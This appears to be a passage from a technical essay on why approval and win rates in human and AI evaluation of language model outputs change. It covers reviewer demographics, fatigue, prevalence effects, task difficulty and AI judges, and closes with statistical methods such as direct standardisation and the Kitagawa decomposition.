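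A rating can depend on what else the reviewer has seen. When crowd workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together, the difference in relevance scores grew to 0.79, because GPT-2's score fell by 0.74 while the human score stayed roughly the same. Karpinska and colleagues suspect that people who see only incoherent stories rate them more generously. The teachers said they needed to read 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, but most crowd workers rated only one or two.

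Some crowd workers also barely read the stories. On average, 42% of the ratings came from people who typically spent under 40 seconds on each task, while the teachers spent about 70 seconds on each human-written story. On one day, removing the fast workers' ratings raised the average coherence score of the human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33.

The researchers ran the human-story task on three days to see whether the scores would repeat, with the same instructions and entry requirements but new workers each time. Average relevance was 3.71, 3.71 and 3.46, and average likability was 3.37, 3.73 and 3.42. GPT-2's stories were as relevant to the prompt as the human stories by the third day's scores, but about a quarter of a point behind by the scores from either of the other days. Recent evaluations can be just as hard to repeat. In *ReproHum #0669-08*, Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025)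 closely imitated a published evaluation of systems that rewrite text in another style and got significantly different results.

The recent study most similar to the story experiment used stronger models, and its reviewers chose between two passages instead of rating each one. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), AI models and trained writers imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The reviewers were 28 people trained in writing programmes and 516 other college-educated readers, none of whom knew which passages were AI-written.

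When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained writers chose the AI passage as better written about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. (The paper gives odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which compare the odds of choosing the AI with the odds of choosing the human and so are the squares of the ordinary odds.) General readers agreed with one another very little, but indecision alone is unlikely to explain their result, because it would bring the share towards 50% rather than well past it. The two groups probably valued different things. Passages that a detection program rated as more obviously AI-written did worse among the trained writers, but the rating made much less difference to the general readers' choices.

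After the researchers trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works, trained writers chose the AI passage 58% of the time and general readers 70%. Replacing one group with the other would have moved the AI's win rate by 12 points, compared with 30 points before that training. The effect of changing reviewers can differ between models, so a developer can't measure it once and subtract the same number from every later model.

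For ordinary chatbot answers, the effect on win rates can be much smaller. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between six models. In 2,885 of these comparisons, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Within that subset, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In about three-fifths of the differences, one group called a tie and the other named a winner.

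The reversals partly cancelled out, so switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points and did not change their ranking. Jha warns against relying much on this result, because two of the six models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping ranks. It is also unclear how much of the 9.2% comes from expertise. Two experts disagreed on half of all comparisons, and with only two per item, the data can't show how often one pair of experts would have reversed another.

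### HUMAINE and differences by age, ethnicity and politics

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) looked for differences across a much broader population. Their project, HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. They sampled 22 groups (strata) defined by country plus age, ethnicity or political affiliation. One person could count towards several groups, for instance as a Hispanic American, a Democrat and someone aged 18 to 34.

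Each reviewer picked a topic and wrote messages that went to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, the reviewer chose a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and safety. A program paired the models, favouring pairs whose result was hard to predict.

The analysis extends the Bradley–Terry model to include ties and group differences. For models A and B, it defines an advantage

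η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3

where θ is a model's general skill and u is the sum of three adjustments, for the reviewer's age group, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the three together on the same scale as one. The probabilities are then

P(A wins) = e^η/Z, P(tie) = ν/Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η)/Z

with Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν. A larger ν means more ties. The adjustments for each characteristic average to zero across its groups, so they describe departures from the general preference. The model is hierarchical, meaning that it also estimates how large such adjustments tend to be and shrinks those with little evidence behind them towards zero. Someone who is young, Black and Republican gets the sum of three adjustments, with no extra term for the combination.

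Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age divided reviewers more than ethnicity or politics did. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

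A shift of 2.8 places may sound larger than it is, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a tiny change in score could move one of them several places. But this applies to all three characteristics, and the strata were of similar size, so it doesn't explain why the shift was largest for age.

Reviewers aged 55 and over also called more ties on the overall question than those aged 18 to 34 (12.5% against 9.7%). Petrova and colleagues describe this as a 29% rise in indecisiveness, but it would barely change a win rate. If model A wins three-quarters of decided comparisons and a tie counts as half a win, A scores 72.6% with the younger group's ties and 71.9% with the older group's. The choice of question has a much larger effect, since reviewers called a tie 10% of the time overall but 65% of the time on trust and safety. On the same assumptions, that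 difference would lower A's score from 72.5% to 59%.

The statistical model has a separate tie parameter, ν, for each question but not for each age group. It therefore treats equally matched models as equally likely to tie among 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds, although the observed tie rates suggest that this likelihood differs by age.

The age differences are hard to interpret mainly because reviewers chose their own topics. Health made up 12.9% of conversations and sport 8.8%. If older people asked more about health, a model that was good at health questions would rise in their ranking even if both age groups would have judged the same conversation alike. Both models in a comparison received the same messages, which makes each comparison fair, but different age groups were not judging the same tasks. The difference in tie rates has the same problem, and differences in which models were paired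 may add to it because the program ran a separate tournament for each stratum. In Jha's data, by contrast, experts and crowd workers judged the same pairs of answers, so a difference in tasks can't explain their disagreements.

All three authors work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and sells the demographically balanced samples of people that the paper argues developers need. That is no reason to dismiss the figures, and the team released its data, but an independent repeat with assigned topics would be useful.

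### Weighting reviewers to match a population

HUMAINE's strata were of similar size, but the groups they represent are not, so Petrova and colleagues adjusted the results to census data. For each model, they took the average of its group adjustments, using each group's share of the population as the weight, and added this to the model's general skill:

θ_pop = θ + (average u for age + average u for ethnicity + average u for politics)/√3

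Suppose a model's adjustments are 0.2 among the young, 0 among the middle-aged and −0.2 among the old. With equal weights, they average to zero. In a population that is 20% young, 30% middle-aged and 50% old, the average is −0.06, and dividing by √3 gives −0.035. Against an otherwise equal opponent with no such adjustments, the model's share of decided comparisons falls from 50% to 48.3%. Weighting makes a large difference only when the groups disagree strongly and the sample's makeup differs greatly from the population's.

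The same method works for approve-or-reject labels. Suppose 90 of 100 reviewers are under 55 and approve 85% of outputs, while the 10 older ones approve 75%. The raw approval rate is 84%. If 40% of the target population is 55 or over, the weighted rate is 81%. Each older reviewer now has a weight of 4 and each younger one a weight of 2/3, which makes the estimate about as precise as one from 50 equally weighted reviewers. Recruiting more older people from the start, as HUMAINE did, avoids much of this loss of precision.

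Weighting corrects only for characteristics that the developer has recorded. HUMAINE's adjustment covers age, ethnicity and politics but not gender, education or income. It also assumes that a 60-year-old who takes online studies for money judges chatbots like other 60-year-olds, which is doubtful. If a supplier replaces lenient 30-year-olds with strict ones, weighting by age will not correct the resulting drop in approval.

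### Practice, fatigue and recent items

A pool can also change its judgments while its members stay the same. Karpinska and colleagues used new workers on each of their three days, so we can't tell from their results a change in people from a change in how the same people judged. But they also asked two of the teachers to re-rate 60 stories that had caused the most disagreement, and in about 20% of cases one of them changed their earlier rating. Some changes like these raise the average and others lower it, so approval moves only if reviewers change mostly in one direction.

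Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, looked for changes in accuracy within a single session. They used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. The workers' average accuracy was 94.9%. Mou and colleagues compared each person's first 100 pictures with the last 100 and found 18 people whose accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points. If everyone had a constant accuracy of 95%, chance would produce only one or two drops that large.

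Half of the 18 people had passed the dataset's attention checks. One of them started well, fell to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch mid-session, then recovered. Another improved over the first few pictures, was nearly perfect for most of the session and declined in the second half. So practice and fatigue can both affect the same person within one session, and attention checks may miss these changes.

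Even so, 18 people are 0.7% of the workforce. If each had lost 30 points, the group's average accuracy would have fallen by only about 0.2 points. Drift by a few workers matters more when they do much of the work, as in the story experiment, where a handful of people supplied over half the ratings. Sorting pictures is also easier than judging chatbot answers, and a fall in accuracy needn't lower approval, since a tired reviewer may approve everything.

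Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy scans in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. This looks like fatigue, but if different radiologists read at different times, some of the gap may come from differences between them.

Recent items can shift a reviewer's standard even when the reviewer isn't tired. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some participants, who began to call purple dots blue. The effect persisted when the researchers warned people about it or paid them to be consistent. It reversed when blue dots became more common.

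One of the seven studies, in which participants decided whether to allow 240 proposed experiments, comes closer to reviewing. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. If reviewers of AI outputs do the same, they will become stricter as a model improves. Suppose a model's outputs are 40% bad, 20% borderline and 40% good, and reviewers approve all the good ones and half of the borderline ones, for an approval rate of 50%. An update then changes the mix to 10% bad, 20% borderline and 70% good. If reviewers kept the same standards, approval would rise to 80%, but if they now approve only a quarter of the borderline outputs, it will rise to 75%.

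Later experiments make the direction of this effect less certain. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and medical professionals to identify abnormal blood cells, whose share fell from 50% to 20% during the task. When told after each answer whether it was right, participants became less willing to call a cell abnormal as abnormal cells grew rarer, the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found. Without that feedback, there was little or no change. After reviewing earlier work, Lyu and colleagues judge that the tendency to miss rare targets is stronger and more consistent than the effect Levari and colleagues found. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found much the same pattern as the blood cell study, and found that one block of images affected judgments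 in the next.

If a supplier tells reviewers after every item whether they were right, they might therefore overlook more bad outputs as these become rare, and approval would rise too much. Without feedback, approval might rise too little or be unaffected. None of these experiments involved chatbot outputs, so developers should check for these effects by having reviewers judge some of the same items again.

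### The reviewer-strain hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that reviewers under sustained strain from distressing work come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over ones that move on to practical advice. These reviewers would be weighting criteria differently, so win rates could change as well as approval. Checking whether reviewers agree would not reveal the change if most of them were under the same strain.

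Psychological strain on reviewers might come from distressing conversations in the preference task or from their other work, such as labeling violent material for safety filters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite extensive evidence of such strain among content moderators, but they acknowledge that there is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. They have no measurements showing that strain changed any preference label.

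Suppose a fraction f of labels comes from strained reviewers, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ. That answer's overall win rate then rises by f × δ. With assumed values of f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, it goes from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this shift, because it always goes in the same direction.

Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 reviewers give one label each and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments in the same group. The effective number of independent reviewers is 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 48. The standard error of a 50% win rate then rises from 1.6 points to 7.2, more than twice the size of the shift. The correlation is an assumption too, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has measured it for this kind of work.

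They predict that reviewers' preference for validating answers grows with cumulative exposure to distressing content. This is the only one of their five predictions that directly concerns reviewers, and testing it requires companies' private records. The other four concern finished models. For example, signs of the bias should be strongest in replies to people in distress and weakest in replies to factual questions. Their audit plan would give each model 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases, and measure how early and how often the replies validate the user's feelings.

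The planned pilot can't test the hypothesis, as its designers recognise. It would compare three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model, from successive stages of training. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for that training, so human strain could have entered only indirectly. A company might also have made its chatbot warm on purpose. The pilot would show only whether the measurements are reliable and pick up differences between models.

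A company with reviewer identities and timestamps could run a better test. It could assign distressing and neutral conversations in random order, with proper support for the reviewers, and compare how the same people judge a common set of answers after each type of conversation. If their choices didn't change, it would be much less plausible that distressing conversations alter preferences within a session, though testing for the effects of strain that builds up over months would require a longer study.

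## How task difficulty moves approval

Approval can also change because the tasks change, even if the same people judge in the same way. People often explain a drop in approval by saying the tasks got harder, which could mean that the tasks are harder to do, that the outputs are harder to judge, or that the two outputs in a comparison are closer in quality.

Harder tasks lower output quality, q(x,y), at the same capability. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), eight AI systems answered questions about the European Union's AI Act, and an annotator rated each question's difficulty. Under a strict scoring rule, 16.6% of answers to easy questions failed, compared with 30.8% for hard ones. Under a looser rule, the two failure rates were about the same, so the effect of difficulty on measured quality depends on how strictly answers are scored.

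A reviewer can check a train time against a timetable in seconds but may need an hour to check an equally accurate summary of a long contract. Decisiveness, b, is lower when an output is harder to judge, so it depends on the task as well as the reviewer. Suppose an output has a quality of 2, with s and h at zero. Halving b from 1 to 0.5 lowers its chance of approval from 88% to 73%. The task offset, h, represents any general lean toward approving or rejecting outputs that are hard to check. With b still at 0.5, approval rises back to 88% if reviewers give these outputs the benefit of the doubt (h = −1) and falls to 50% if they reject what they can't confirm (h = 1).

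In a close comparison, the quality gap is small. If model A's outputs have a quality of 2 and its opponent's have 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and with b = 1, A wins 82% of the time. If the opponent then improves to 1.7, the gap shrinks to 0.3 and A's win rate falls to 57%. The quality of A's outputs hasn't changed, and reviewers who saw them alone would approve them as often as before. If A had improved to 2.5 and the opponent to 2.2, A's win rate would still have fallen to 57%.

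A task can be difficult in one of these ways and easy in another. A crossword is hard to solve but easy to check against the printed solution. Two competent thank-you notes are easy to write, but a reviewer may choose between them almost at random.

### Near-ties in Chatbot Arena and Llama 2

Making tasks harder can raise or lower one model's win rate against another. Suppose models A and B succeed independently, and reviewers pick the correct answer when only one model is right and otherwise choose at random. On easy tasks, where A succeeds 98% of the time and B 95%, exactly one is right on 7% of tasks, and A's win rate is 51.5%. On harder tasks, where A succeeds 60% of the time and B 30%, exactly one is right on 54% of tasks, and A's win rate rises to 65%. On tasks so hard that A succeeds 5% of the time and B 2%, A's win rate falls back to 51.5%.

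*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that people comparing two models' answers were more likely to declare a draw on the easiest queries. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models. GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty of 3,000 of the users' queries from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on queries rated 0, but none of the other ratings made a significant difference. The hardest queries may not have produced extra draws because users seldom ask things that both models fail at, or because users can't tell when both have failed.

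The gap between two models' overall ratings had little to do with how often they drew. Even among the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely. A draw on a question about the capital of Italy shows that the two answers were equally good, but the models may still differ in capability. Tang and colleagues also found that ignoring draws when updating the ratings usually made them slightly better at predicting later votes.

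Extra draws on easy queries pull a win rate towards 50%, as ties did in HUMAINE. If model A wins three-quarters of the comparisons that aren't draws, and a draw counts as half a win, a rise in draws from 30% to 41% lowers A's win rate from 67.5% to about 65%.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early example of a shift towards near-ties. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for its Llama 2 family of language models in 14 weekly batches. For each comparison, a reviewer wrote a prompt, saw answers from two variants of the model, picked one and graded the preference on a scale from "negligibly better / unsure" to "significantly better". Over the 14 batches, the share of labels with the lowest grade rose steeply, while the share with the highest fell.

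Touvron and colleagues attribute the drop in strong preferences to better models. They argue that as each round of training improved the chat model, reviewers had to choose between two equally good answers. If this explanation is right, the labels shifted because both answers improved, and a team that read fewer strong preferences as a bad sign would have been wrong.

This is plausible, but two variants can both improve without the gap between them narrowing. If their scores go from 2 and 0.5 to 3 and 1.5, they are still 1.5 apart. For the gap to narrow, the weaker one has to improve faster, or both have to approach a level of quality above which reviewers can't see any difference. The variants might also have become more alike because they came from the same training process, which would produce near-ties whether the answers were good or bad.

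Several other things changed over the same weeks. Meta kept adding reviewers, and the batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. The average example, including the earlier conversation, grew from 547 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,008. Most of that growth came from longer turns, since the number of turns was about the same in the first and last batches. Longer conversations take more work to judge. Meta had also asked reviewers to start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. New reviewers might have chosen "unsure" more often than the original ones, and the original reviewers might have chosen it more often as the texts got longer. Touvron and colleagues did not separate these possibilities, so the cause they give is their interpretation.

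### Agreement on easy and hard comparisons

Agreement between reviewers is a common measure of task difficulty. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired reviewers to compare summaries of Reddit posts and did some of the comparisons themselves as a check. Random choices would match the researchers' choices 50% of the time. The least proficient reviewers agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two random samples from the same trained model. The most proficient agreed about 85% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a summary written by a person and one from a model trained only to imitate such summaries.

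Both the reviewers and the comparisons differ between those two figures, so the 20-point range doesn't show how much is due to difficulty. Working that out would require knowing how often the least proficient reviewers agreed with the researchers on the easiest comparisons. Difficulty would account for 15 of the 20 points if they agreed 80% of the time, but only 5 if they agreed 70% of the time.

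Agreement among the researchers is more informative, because their skill presumably varied less. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, which suggests that difficulty alone can lower agreement by about 15 points. When they had discussed the comparisons together, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion may have revealed things they had missed, though people who discuss a question also tend to converge for social reasons.

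Even with skill held constant, agreement can't tell a comparison that is hard to judge from one that is close. If each of two people independently prefers the first summary with probability p, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If all comparisons of one kind have the same p, 80% agreement implies that p is 0.89, and 65% implies 0.77. The log-odds, 2.06 and 1.23, equal decisiveness multiplied by the quality gap, so that product is 40% lower for the hardest comparisons. Agreement would drop by the same amount if the summaries were 40% closer in quality or if the researchers were 40% less sensitive to the difference. Two samples from one model are probably closer in quality than a model's summary and a person's, so closeness likely explains at least part of the drop.

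### What reviewers do when they are unsure

For approve-or-reject labels, the effect of harder checking depends on how reviewers treat outputs they can't check. Suppose a share c of the outputs is correct. Reviewers can check a share k of them, whether correct or not, and judge those without error. They approve the rest with probability g. Then

P(approve) = k·c + (1 − k)·g

When reviewers can check everything, the approval rate equals c, the share of outputs that are correct. As checking gets harder, the approval rate moves towards g, the share of unchecked outputs that reviewers approve. It therefore rises if g is greater than c and falls if g is less than c.

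Suppose 80% of outputs are correct and the share that reviewers can check drops from 90% to 50%. If reviewers approve everything they can't check, approval rises from 82% to 90%. If they approve half of it, approval falls from 77% to 65%. The share of wrong outputs they approve rises in both cases, from 10% to 50% in the first and from 5% to 25% in the second. A fall in overall approval on hard-to-check tasks is therefore not evidence that reviewers are catching more errors.

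A controlled experiment found people leaning towards accepting answers in some cases and towards rejecting them in others. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to accept or reject 15 short answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about endangered animals. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong on average. They gave a third of the participants the full article, a third the three passages most relevant to the answer, and a third an explanation by another AI prompted to justify the answer. The last two columns below aren't in the paper but are calculated from the two before them and the 30% error rate.

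| Help for checking | Answers accepted | Judgments that were right | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

The acceptance rate was 22 points higher with the AI explanation than with the passages, although the answers were equally good. Accuracy differed by only 2 points because people wrongly rejected more correct answers with the passages but missed more errors with the explanation, and these mistakes nearly balanced out.

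By the formula above, people with the full article and people with the passages could each check about 65% of answers. Of the answers they could not check, the full-article group accepted 74% and the passages group accepted 55%. For the explanation group, the formula implies that people could check only 39% of answers and accepted 97% of the rest. It fits this group less well, because they were on average as confident in their judgments as the other groups, so some of them may have been persuaded rather than unsure.

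Irons and colleagues compared short answers, such as where a study took place, with lists and summaries. Participants judged the lists and summaries less accurately and with less confidence. All groups accepted short answers at similar rates, but for lists and summaries, people with the AI explanation accepted the most and people with the passages the least. The researchers suggest that the explanation group was avoiding effort, while the passages group may have preferred to reject answers they couldn't confirm from three paragraphs. They describe this as speculation from an exploratory analysis. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and professional reviewers might behave differently.

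People also leaned towards acceptance in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which examined 122 low-confidence questions. The AI had answered only 46 of them (38%) correctly. Participants who saw its suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the incorrect ones, or about 67% overall if each question got the same number of responses.

Reviewers are especially likely to miss small errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 29% of ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four, and objected to 10% of the AI's correct ratings. Smaller errors are also less serious, so the experts may have been right to accept some of them. But if a model improves by eliminating its obvious mistakes first,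 reviewers will tend to miss the errors that remain, and approval may overstate the model's quality.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same tendency to miss rare targets described earlier for blood cells. When the cases people had to find (positive cases) became more common, people missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the positive cases when only 10% of cases were positive, and collecting more judgments per case didn't reduce the misses. Reviewers of AI outputs may likewise become more suspicious when harder tasks lead to more errors, and approval would then fall by more than quality did.

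### When the judge is an AI

Some teams use language models to judge outputs, and these models can reject more answers when they see a detailed account of how each was reached. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. Each recommendation always came with the same customer reviews, but the account of how the recommending model had reached it ranged from none to a step-by-step description of its supposed checks. The judges caught at least 99% of the planted errors whichever account they saw. But as the accounts became more detailed, the most affected judge went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%.

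This judge could still recognise errors, but its threshold for approval was much higher. In the notation, the task offset, h, rose by 2.9 with quality unchanged. The size of the change varied widely among the other judges, and two Anthropic models barely changed. Labeling each review with the restaurant it described greatly reduced the wrongful rejections, which suggests that much of the problem was difficulty matching evidence to claims.

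AI judges can also reject correct answers because the problem is hard. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as judges of one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. The judges accepted a smaller share of correct answers as the problems got harder, but their acceptance of wrong answers showed no consistent trend. Approval therefore falls on hard problems both because fewer answers are correct and because the judges recognise fewer of the correct ones. The judges also caught a far smaller share of the errors made by strong models than by weak ones.

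Replacing human judges with AI can reverse the relation between difficulty and approval. In *TuringQ* (2024), language models answered questions about the theory of computation. Human graders gave the answers an average of 89.9% on basic questions about axioms and 48.9% on the harder level-3 questions. An AI grader gave 68.6% on the basic questions and 77.5% on the harder ones, apparently because it favoured complicated answers even when they were partly wrong. If the share of basic questions in a mix of these two types fell from 75% to 25%, the human graders' average would drop from 80% to 59%, while the AI grader's would rise from 71% to 75%. This may no longer happen with today's much stronger models, but a team would have to check its own judge.

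### Measuring difficulty without the approval rate

A team that blames a drop in approval on harder tasks needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on approval. Suppose the team calls a task easy if reviewers approve at least 85% of the outputs for it. In the earlier example, a rise of 0.54 in every reviewer's severity lowered approval from 90% to 84% on easy tasks and from 60% to 47% on hard ones. No task would then count as easy, and the team would conclude that the tasks got harder when the reviewers had become stricter.

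Chance causes a similar problem when each task has only a few labels. If every task has a true approval rate of 80% and gets three labels, about one task in ten will get at most one approval. If a team sets these aside as the hard tasks and collects new labels for them the next month, approval will return to about 80%, and the team may credit a new model with the improvement.

Reward-model scores have the same circularity, because the reward model learned from the same labels. Touvron and colleagues inferred that their later prompts were harder partly because a reward model gave lower scores to the chat model's answers. But training on comparisons between answers to the same prompt doesn't ensure that scores are comparable across prompts, so a lower score need not mean a harder prompt. The scores did track separate human ratings of answer quality, which suggests that they can be compared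 across prompts to some extent, but those ratings also depend on who gave them. Meta's instruction to write more complex prompts is better evidence that the prompts became harder, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the answers.

When tasks have known answers, a team can measure how hard they are to do by how often people or models fail at them. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) uses questions from South Korea's national university entrance exam, 339 of which have official student error rates. For 78 of these questions, the error rate was at least 76%. Zhou and colleagues instead had 15 models attempt each problem 64 times and took the average share of correct answers.

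Failure rates for models and people can differ, however. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) found that models did much worse on Japanese quiz questions whose answers had no Wikipedia article of their own, while people were largely unaffected. Model pass rates seem to predict the quality of a model's outputs better than human pass rates do, but they may be a poor measure of how hard those outputs are for people to check. For open-ended tasks with no correct answer, a rater who hasn't seen the outputs or the labels can rate the difficulty of the prompts, as GPT-4.1 did for Tang and colleagues.

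The time people take to judge an output depends on their effort as well as on how hard the output is to judge. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with the AI explanation took 25 seconds per correct judgment, against 46 seconds for those with the full article, but they missed far more errors. A better test of difficulty is to mix in outputs with known errors and count how many the reviewers miss on each kind of task. The errors should be similar in size and subtlety across tasks, or the results will partly reflect which errors the team chose.

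Judging difficulty can also be measured by how unpredictable the ratings are after accounting for quality and severity. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, using 1,600 news summaries that eight people and 17 language models had rated for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. They estimated each summary's quality and each judge's severity, used these to predict every rating, and measured difficulty as the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. This measure still depends on the ratings, but a uniform rise in severity shouldn't make a summary look harder to judge. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that a large distance can also mean the statistical model is wrong.

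Models had more trouble judging factual consistency, and people had more trouble judging coherence. Their difficulty scores had a correlation of only 0.145, compared with 0.37 for their estimates of quality. A team that uses an AI judge to find the tasks its human reviewers will struggle with may therefore pick the wrong ones.

To measure how close two outputs are in quality, a team can have separate people score each one alone against a fixed rubric and then take the difference. Grouping comparisons by the source of the outputs before anyone judges them takes less work. Two samples from one model will usually be closer in quality than samples from a strong model and a weak one. The grouping must use what the team already knew about the models, because ranking them by the new win rates would make the measure circular again.

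## Separating a change of mix from a change of rates

A team that knows which tasks are hard and which reviewers are strict can sort its labels into cells, one for each combination of reviewer type and task type. The overall approval rate is a weighted average of the rates in the cells:

P = Σ w_k·p_k

where w_k is cell k's share of the labels and p_k is the approval rate within it. P can change when the shares change, even if every p_k stays the same.

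| Reviewers and tasks | Approval rate | Share in March | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, easy | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Lenient, hard | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Strict, easy | 75% | 20% | 20% |
| Strict, hard | 45% | 10% | 40% |

Overall approval is 0.5 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.2 × 75 + 0.1 × 45 = 78.5% in March and 65% in April. The approval rate within each cell is the same in both months. The total falls by 13.5 points because 30% of the labels shift from the cell with the highest approval rate to the cell with the lowest, where the rate is 45 points lower (0.3 × 45 = 13.5).

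Suppose the model also improved in April, and approval rose by 3 points in every cell. Total approval would be 68%, still 10.5 points below March. Someone who saw only the totals would probably conclude that the model had got worse, although every kind of reviewer approved a larger share of its outputs on every kind of task.

### Simpson's paradox

This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association appears, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of known cases died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. The overall share was higher in Italy because a larger share of Italy's cases were in the age groups with high death rates.

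The paradox can't occur if the mix stays the same, because a rise in every cell then has to raise the total. It also can't occur if April's worst cell has a higher rate than March's best, since a total always lies between its lowest and highest cells. Reversals are rare in randomly generated tables (at most about 3% in one set of simulations). But a change of mix can mislead people without reversing a trend. A smaller change than the one above could have made the 3-point improvement look like 1 point.

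### Direct standardisation

The simplest remedy is to apply one fixed set of shares, w*, to both months:

P_std = Σ w*_k·p_k

Approval in the second version of the example rises from 78.5% to 81.5% with March's shares, from 65% to 68% with April's shares, and from 70% to 73% with equal shares. All three show the 3-point improvement. HUMAINE's census weighting works the same way, with the population's shares as w*.

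Statisticians have used this method on death rates since the 1840s. Curtin and Klein, in *Direct Standardization (Age-Adjusted Death Rates)*, compare two imaginary communities. Community A has the lower death rate at every age but many more old people, so its overall rate is 50 per 1,000, against 40 in community B. With the same age distribution for both, A's rate is 42 and B's is 52. They stress that an adjusted rate is artificial and useful only for comparison with another rate adjusted to the same standard. The 81.5% above is an adjusted rate, so a team shouldn't report it as the share of April's outputs that reviewers approved.

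The choice of shares matters when cells move in different directions. Suppose lenient reviewers' approval of easy tasks falls by 4 points and strict reviewers' approval of hard tasks rises by 4. Standardised approval then falls by 1.6 points with March's shares and rises by 0.8 with April's. Curtin and Klein advise against standardising in such cases and recommend looking at the separate rates. That is good advice for a team with no particular population in mind, but a team that has committed to a fixed set of tasks and a target population of reviewers has a reason to prefer one set of shares, and can report the standardised rate alongside the separate ones.

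### The Kitagawa decomposition

Standardisation removes the effect of the mix but doesn't say how large it was. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer, published a method in 1955 that divides the whole change into two parts. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, give the formula. With primes for April, it is

P′ − P = Σ (w′_k − w_k)·(p_k + p′_k)/2 + Σ (p′_k − p_k)·(w_k + w′_k)/2

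The first sum is the composition effect, the part of the change that comes from a different mix. It multiplies each cell's change in share by its average approval rate over the two months. The second sum is the rate effect, which multiplies each cell's change in approval rate by its average share. When approval rises by 3 points in every cell, the composition effect is −13.5 points and the rate effect is +3, which add up to the observed −10.5.

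That example is unusually simple because every cell changed by the same amount. Suppose instead that approval rises only among strict reviewers of hard tasks, from 45% to 55%. April's total is then 69%, which is 9.5 points below March's. The 10-point rise contributes 1 point to the total if it is weighted by the cell's share of labels in March (10%), but 4 points if it is weighted by the cell's share in April (40%).

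The difference of 3 points is the interaction, Σ (w′_k − w_k)·(p′_k − p_k). It is positive here because approval rose in the cell that grew. It exists only because the mix and the rates both changed, so it isn't a third cause, and the data give no basis for attributing it to one or the other. Kitagawa's two-part formula splits it equally between them, while a three-part version reports it separately.

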